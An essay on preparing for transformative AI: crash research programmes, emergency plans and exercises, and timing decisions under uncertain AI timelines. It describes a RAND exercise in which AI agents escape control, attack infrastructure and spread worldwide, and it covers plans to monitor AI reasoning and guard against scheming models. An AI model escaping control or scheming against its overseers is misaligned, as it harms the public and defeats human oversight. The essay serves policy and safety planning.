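The best-known official call for a Manhattan Project in AI sought to build AI rather than make it safe. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and in 2024 urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. *How Trump can make AI safe*, a commentary in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, calls for a project on the same model to keep AI under human control. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) had already proposed secure government data centres and compulsory joint safety research.

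*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes in more detail what a national project would need. It asks which safety research should be prepared so that AI systems can take it over as soon as they are able to do it, and suggests collecting detailed lists of open problems from leading researchers. It also asks for a plan that would let a project either build aligned AI or notice in time that its strategy was too dangerous.

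Existing public programmes are far smaller than these crash programmes. The UK AI Security Institute and other governments, companies and charities back the Alignment Project, a research fund of just over £27 million. OpenAI announced its $7.5 million commitment to the fund in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. The fund is less than a five-hundredth of what the Manhattan Project cost in 2008 prices. AI companies also pay for their own safety research, so total spending on alignment is higher, but there is plainly room for more.

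Supporters of a crash programme can point to the Manhattan Project, whose leaders knew little about what would work. In late 1942 DuPont thought plutonium could be mass-produced by 1945 at the earliest, and that the chances were low. The leaders paid for several methods because none was sure to work, and a government could back many approaches to alignment for the same reason. If the fastest AI forecasts are right, money saved for later will be worth little. AI systems can already fix some measurable failures cheaply, and more computing power would let them attempt many more fixes. Even a programme that missed its goal would leave behind better tools and more experienced people, as the war on cancer did.

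The main objection is that researchers know less about what alignment requires than physicists knew about what a bomb required in 1942. Nobody then knew which factory would succeed, but physicists could say roughly how many kilograms of which material they needed, and could measure whether they had it. Alignment has no such specification. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that researchers use the word for competing aims, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) denies that there is a solution to find. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites "Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment", which objects to treating alignment as a purely technical problem that people will either solve or fail to solve.

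The essay *Manhattan project for aligned AI* describes what a hypothetical project with a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars would need before it started. It would need a fairly small set of concepts and tools that gave it a rough route to aligned AI. Its managers and researchers would also have to agree that AI built without an understanding of how to make it safe could threaten humanity's survival. According to the essay, a project started without these would probably not attract many of the best AI scientists. Recruitment may be easier now that so many machine learning researchers publish on safety, but they mostly work on questions with benchmarks.

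A large programme could also do harm. Its managers would have to show results, so they would probably favour work that is easy to measure. Early funding could commit the field to a mistaken idea, as happened with the search for cancer viruses. A government that paid for the project might also come to care more about the powerful AI it was studying than about safety. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues more broadly that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course.

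These objections apply strongly to one big project with a single plan, less to spending much more on many independent teams, and hardly at all to fixing failures that researchers can already measure. For the deeper questions, the British report of 1941 may be a better model than the factories that followed. A small committee spent about fifteen months working out whether a bomb was possible, how much material it needed and how long it would take. The report wrongly dismissed plutonium, but it described the goal well enough for others to find the best way to reach it. A similar committee for alignment would cost little, and if it failed, that would be a good reason not to start a large-scale programme on those questions yet.

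### Plans and powers prepared in advance

Other work can be done early and then left until it is needed. In July 2004, worried about biological attacks, Congress gave regulators the power to authorise a medicine in an emergency before it has full approval. Regulators used this power for the Covid-19 vaccines sixteen years later, in December 2020, which let people have Pfizer's vaccine eight months before its full approval in August 2021.

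In 2016 British officials rehearsed a flu pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus, and afterwards they drafted a bill with the emergency powers they thought they would need. The government based the Coronavirus Act on that draft, and Parliament passed the Act in six days in March 2020.

Preparations of this kind can fail if nobody maintains or tests them. In 2012 the American government contracted Emergent BioSolutions to keep a factory in Baltimore ready to make vaccines in a pandemic. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the factory contaminated one company's vaccine with ingredients from another's, and millions of doses had to be thrown away. Crimson Contagion, an American exercise in 2019, simulated a flu pandemic that began in China. It revealed confusion about which agency was in charge, and the government hadn't resolved this when the real pandemic started a few months later.

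For AI, most of these preparations don't exist yet. California, New York and the EU require companies to report AI incidents, but The Future Society, a nonprofit, points out that no American federal plan covers what happens after a system crosses a dangerous threshold. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when an AI escaping human control should set off an emergency response. China is extending its national emergency framework to advanced AI, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), but in 2025 it was still working out how to prevent such emergencies and give warning of them. The paper suggests borrowing from AI companies' policies, which tie safety measures planned in advance to the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

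RAND has rehearsed such a crisis with current and former American officials and policy analysts. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise, run four times, in which they played the president's security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through networks around the world.

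The players wanted to mobilise against China if it was responsible for the attack, but wanted its help at once if the AI was acting alone. They thought doing both would be very hard, so they needed a way to trace an attack quickly. They also wanted a list of the systems to disconnect first, a way to shut those systems down, communications that the AI couldn't have compromised, and a private channel to Beijing.

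Much of this can be used quickly but takes a long time to create. Suppose officials need three weeks to agree that they face an emergency, two weeks to get legal authority, one week to find out who operates the affected machines and two days to switch them off. The response would take more than six weeks, in a scenario where the agents spread worldwide in one week. If the officials had done everything except switch off the machines beforehand, it would take two days.

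European officials had similar trouble in table-top exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). Without agreed thresholds, the players spent their time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis. They had to rely on the developer's own account of the model's risks, and international negotiations were too slow to help.

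These exercises are good at finding gaps, but they don't show that filling the gaps would lead to better decisions. The players were reacting to an invented crisis, and a government could write every plan they asked for and then face a different crisis. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues suggest giving some future players the missing tools, such as quick attribution, which would test how much the tools help better than asking players what they wish they had.

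Writing the plans needn't take long. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) recommends that European leaders receive a first report on preparedness within six months of commissioning it. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government involve AI companies in updating its existing plans for cyber incidents and hold regular exercises. Updating those plans would be quicker than writing new ones. In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which brings the players' private channel to Beijing closer to reality. Both governments could rehearse using it before they have an incident to report.

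## What to start first when the arrival date is unknown

The latest starting date for any preparation is the date it must work minus its lead time. For example, if a developer needs two years to build a secure data centre and wants to train a model there from January 2029, it has to start building by January 2027.

Cryptographers use a version of this rule called Mosca's inequality. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations must replace vulnerable encryption before large quantum computers exist, and sooner still if their data has to stay secret for a long time. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years the replacement will take, and *z* the years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption. Even an organisation that starts today will fail to protect some of its data if

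*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a bank's messages must stay secret for ten years, replacing its encryption takes five years, and a quantum computer that can break its current encryption is twelve years away. If the bank starts now, the last messages it sends under the old encryption, in year five, must stay secret until year fifteen. An eavesdropper who recorded them could read them from year twelve, so the bank should have started three years ago.

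Some preparations for AI have to be in place well before the danger arrives. If a testing institute takes one year to staff and needs two more to earn a reputation for sound work, a government has to found it three years before ministers need to rely on its findings.

These calculations depend on when transformative AI will arrive, which nobody knows. Mosca faced the same problem with quantum computers, and estimated the chance that one would break a common form of encryption by a given year. A planner can likewise estimate the chance that transformative AI will arrive by a given year.

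### Allowing for an uncertain date

Let *T* be the number of years until transformative AI arrives, *L* a project's lead time, and *V* its value if it is ready in time. If a late project is worth nothing, the project's expected value is

*V* · P(*T* > *L*)

where P(*T* > *L*) is the chance that AI takes longer to arrive than the project takes to finish.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord applies this reasoning to writing a book. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including time to find a publisher and at least a year for readers to respond. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of its value. After his previous book, *The Precipice*, he thought there was no time for another, but he now thinks he gave that worry too much weight.

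Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects that cost the same. One takes a year and is worth 1, and the other takes six years and is worth 3. The table compares them under three distributions of the arrival date.

| Distribution | P(*T* > 1) | P(*T* > 6) | Expected value of one-year project | Expected value of six-year project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Kokotajlo's in early 2026 | 90% | About 40% | 0.90 | 1.20 |
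| Broad | 97% | 75% | 0.97 | 2.25 |

The broad distribution is close to Ord's. The short one is invented, but it gives a 50% chance of arrival within a year. That is the middle of the range Lifland and colleagues gave in November for the probability that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The six-year project is the better choice whenever P(*T* > 6) is more than a third of P(*T* > 1). That condition holds even on Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, though he was already known for expecting AI early. It doesn't hold on the short distribution, which gives a 10% chance of a wait longer than six years, but it would if that chance were 17%. A funder who thinks a long pause in AI development is fairly likely should raise their estimate of that chance.

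### When late work still counts

The formula treats the arrival of transformative AI as a deadline after which nothing helps. This is roughly right for some preparations. A developer can't take back weights that thieves have already copied, and two rivals have little left to bargain over once one of them has won. But a researcher halfway through her training can already do useful work, and a legislature may still want a draft law after the systems it covers have arrived.

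If a late project keeps a share *r* of its value, its expected value becomes

*V* · [P(*T* > *L*) + *r* · P(*T* ≤ *L*)]

On the short distribution, an *r* of just 0.1 gives the six-year project 0.57 and the one-year project 0.55. So the six-year project can be the better choice even for someone who expects AI very soon, as long as finishing late still has some value.

In *Timelines to what?*, tlevin (2026) suggests asking when people will make the most important decisions about AI instead of using a deadline, since some of those decisions will come before transformative AI and some after it. The post gives the example of a two-year master's degree in public policy that starts in January 2027 and makes its holder 40% more effective from graduation until 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033 and nothing counts after that, the degree makes no difference, because five years of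 work at 1.4 times the effect are worth the same as seven years of ordinary work.

To time decisions, tlevin uses rough figures from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who puts 15% of the total importance before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036 and 40% later. A student who is studying for a degree until 2029 misses the 15% but gains 40% of the 45%, or 18%, so the degree is worthwhile.

But one person's work may matter more if AI comes early, because fewer people will be working on the problem and it is clearer which companies and politicians to influence. When tlevin triples the weight of the years before 2029 for this reason, the student gives up 45 points to gain 18 and should skip the degree. The tripling is a guess that tlevin says may be totally wrong, but a multiplier of just over 1.2 would be enough to reverse the answer. With the tripling, the degree would have to double the student's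 effectiveness to break even.

### Ord's advice from 2014

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) gives reasons why an hour of work on threats to humanity's survival or long-term future may be worth more at one time than at another.

Ord's reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer, only to learn that another kind mattered more or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done decades too early was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

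He also gave four reasons for starting early:

- Course setting: if a field is heading in the wrong direction, an early correction saves more wasted effort than a late one.
- Self-improvement: people who learn a skill early, or organisations that fix a weakness early, benefit for longer.
- Growth: an hour spent recruiting people, who then recruit others, might produce a hundred hours of work later. But growth slows once the easiest people to persuade have joined, and growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it collapse.
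- Serial depth: some research has many stages that must follow one another.

Ord was least sure about serial depth, meaning how much of the work has to be done in sequence. The business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead, but Soares later imagined sequences of work lasting 25 years.

Ord concluded that people should spend more of the next decade choosing a direction, gaining skills and growing, and leave more of the research on specific dangers until later. Money, influence and supporters were especially worth building early, because people could use them against whichever danger turned out to matter most. He made an exception for early research that showed whether a risk was real or gave the subject enough academic credibility to attract others. One reader replied that this exception was larger than it looked, because a group has to do interesting research,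 not just talk about it, to attract researchers rather than people who like to talk.

When Ord wrote this in 2014, a survey of 174 experts gave 2040 as the median date for roughly human-level AI. His own median for transformative AI is now 2038, so the date has hardly moved, but half of the wait is over, or nearly all of it on the fastest forecasts. His reasoning now favours much more direct work than it did then, because researchers can study models similar to the ones they worry about, and someone recruited today has far less time to recruit others.

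The warning about nearsightedness has held up well. In 2014 nobody had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so a researcher trying to make such models safe would have had to guess what they would be like. The case for early growth also looks good. At the 22% annual growth in the earlier model of mentors, one extra mentor in 2014 would have become about eleven by now.

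In January 2026 the online forum that hosts the essay asked readers whether their movement should have put more into growth over the past decade and less into research. The few who explained their answers leaned towards growth, and one complained that successful recruitment efforts had repeatedly lost people and money to other work. Their answers are weak evidence because they belong to the movement they were judging. It is harder to judge whether Ord was right about serial depth. If alignment needs a long chain of conceptual work, that work should have begun in the years after 2014, and his advice would have delayed it.

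### The case for acting as if AI will come soon

People preparing for advanced AI disagree about how much of their effort should assume it will arrive early. Those who favour concentrating on early arrival argue that the world will be least prepared if AI comes soon, and that few people will have had the chance to help, so each contribution will count for more.

Delaney adds in *What timelines to act on* that someone who thinks disaster is unlikely overall should probably expect most of the danger to come from early arrival. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI comes early, with a 30% risk of disaster, and an 80% chance that it comes later, with a 5% risk. The total risk is 10%, and early arrival accounts for six of the ten percentage points.

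The near future is also easier to plan for. If AI arrives in 2028, the leading companies, the main methods and the American president will probably be the same as today. Ord points out that by 2035 a financial crash may have ruined today's leading companies, China may be making its own advanced chips, and mass unemployment may have transformed the politics of AI. A detailed plan for that world would involve a lot of guesswork.

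The most practical argument is that work for a late arrival can wait. If AI comes soon, only work that people do now will help, and if it doesn't, they can turn to slower projects later. How good this argument is depends on what waiting costs. If a project starts a year late, it loses its value only if AI arrives in the extra year before it is finished, so the expected cost of the delay is

*V* · P(*L* < *T* ≤ *L* + 1)

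That is the second year from now for the one-year project and the seventh for the six-year project. Suppose the short distribution gives a 15% chance of arrival in the second year and 2% in the seventh. The expected loss from delay is then 0.15 for the one-year project and 0.06 for the six-year project, so the quick project is more urgent. If the broad distribution gives 3% and 4% for the same years, the expected losses are 0.03 and 0.12. The claim that slow work can wait is therefore sound if AI is coming soon, but much weaker for someone who is unsure when it will arrive.

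### The case for slow projects

Ord agrees that governments give far too little attention to early arrival. But he thinks people already working on AI safety may give it too much weight, and that they underrate projects that take five years or more. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time even after accounting for the chance that AI arrives first.

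Ord gives two examples of slow projects. In 2009 he and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give a share of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. About ten years ago his colleague Allan Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, a term Ord didn't then understand, and hundreds of people now work in it. These examples show how much slow projects can achieve, but Ord chose them because they succeeded, and both projects had the time they needed.

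In an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord said that the chance of AI coming first might cut the value of a five-year project by a fifth or even by half. That matters little if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative. He suspects that people avoid such projects partly because they imagine feeling like a "chump" if AI makes years of their work obsolete, but a decision can be right even if it turns out badly.

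A funder who can't choose between the short and broad distributions can give them equal weight. The one-year project is then worth about 0.74 and the six-year project about 1.28. The one-year project is worth more only if the funder is more than 86% sure of the short distribution. But if work counts three times as much when AI arrives within six years, the one-year project is worth about 1.36, slightly more than the six-year project. So two people who agree about when AI is likely to arrive can still disagree about what to fund, because they disagree about how much more their work would achieve if AI came early.

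Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* compares what the same effort could achieve if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is. Its main argument is that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Its two authors each estimated how good the future would be without a takeover, and both gave the highest figure for 2035. They thought a very early arrival would make it easier for a few people to seize power, and a very late one would give authoritarian states more influence.

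The paper estimates that the future without a takeover is worth about 30 to 50% more if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. The paper suggests that experienced researchers and policymakers who can act at once could probably reduce the risk by at least that much more if AI arrives in 2027, so they should concentrate on early arrival. Funders probably couldn't, because they could spend so little of their money well by 2027, so they should focus on dates nearer 2035. People who want to improve the future in other ways, for example by preventing coups, may do the most good if AI comes around 2045.

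The paper describes its numbers as guesses and says its ranking might have been different on another day. It also dates from January 2026, before forecasters moved their predicted arrival dates earlier. If arrival in 2027 is twice as likely as arrival in 2035, the required cut in risk falls to between 0.65 and 0.75 points, which many more people could achieve.

The two sides agree more on splitting the work between quick and slow preparations than on how much effort each should get. Ord told Wiblin that planning for AI is like protecting a town from a volcano that may erupt in one year or in ten. The town can write an evacuation plan in time for an early eruption, but it should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, which take longer. No one person has to do both kinds of work, but the danger is that everyone prepares for the same arrival date. Someone who already advises a minister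 on AI should carry on, and someone with a rare chance to build a new institution shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive before it is ready.

### A plan without the slow options

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research tries to work out what could still be done if AI came very soon. He imagines a company that expects to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 and will follow any safety plan that delays it by no more than three months. He assumes no major breakthroughs in alignment, no important treaties and no big new laws in the United States or Britain, except perhaps to make some voluntary commitments compulsory.

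Those assumptions look reasonable nearly two years later. Lifland and colleagues now expect an AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027, the year Hobbhahn named. No treaty limits advanced AI, and California's SB 53 mostly requires what large developers had already promised.

His plan has two minimum goals. The company must protect its model weights and research secrets at level 4 or higher on RAND's five-level scale, and the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must not be scheming successfully. If the company meets both goals, he hopes this AI could do a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year, in time to make the next model safe.

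Hobbhahn relies on improved versions of existing methods to reach the second goal. Developers would keep a model's reasoning readable, monitor that reasoning and the model's actions, and add safeguards designed to work even if the model is hostile. They would also study how scheming arises and test whether the other measures work. Basic research on alignment would continue, but the plan doesn't depend on it. He compares the result to a car with brakes but no seat belts or airbags.

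Even this plan needs slow work. Hobbhahn thought companies probably couldn't meet every requirement of security level 5 within two or three years. He warned that some of the protections they would need in 2027 might take years to develop, so companies would have to start on them before they seemed necessary. One reply to his essay pointed out that Google's own safety framework put the company's security at the time below level 3. Hobbhahn also wanted everyone in a company, from interns to executives, to put safety first, with a discipline now found perhaps only in armed forces. He judged this impossible in the time available, so he suggested restricting what most employees could do.

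Another reader thought Hobbhahn made the situation sound too hopeless, because readable reasoning and good monitoring might be enough for the first AI that speeds up safety research, even if some of his other essential measures were missing. Hobbhahn agreed that leaving out an essential measure wouldn't make catastrophe very likely, but said it would still mean taking more risk than humanity should accept.

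The most important objection came from a reader, Akash, who pointed out that the plan assumes governments won't react in time and so leaves out work that could help them react. Officials could see demonstrations of dangerous abilities and hear the risks explained by people who had practised answering objections. Experts could draft emergency plans and proposals for a national or international project in case a government suddenly became concerned. Akash thought such a change was hard to rule out, since the US government had moved quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Hobbhahn welcomed the suggestion and said he would like to see a similar plan focused on governments.

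Akash's objection is a good one, because not all government work is slow. A treaty may take a decade, but experts can prepare a briefing in weeks and an emergency plan in months. Both would still be useful if AI came later than expected. Hobbhahn leaves out governments altogether, and so omits some of the quickest preparations as well as the slowest.

His plan also barely covers what happens after the first trustworthy AI researcher exists. Several readers noted that rivals might steal that system or build their own without the same safeguards. Stopping them would probably require government action. If the United States and China agreed to stop them, they would need a way to verify the agreement, and neither country can build one in the three months that Hobbhahn's imagined company is willing to wait.
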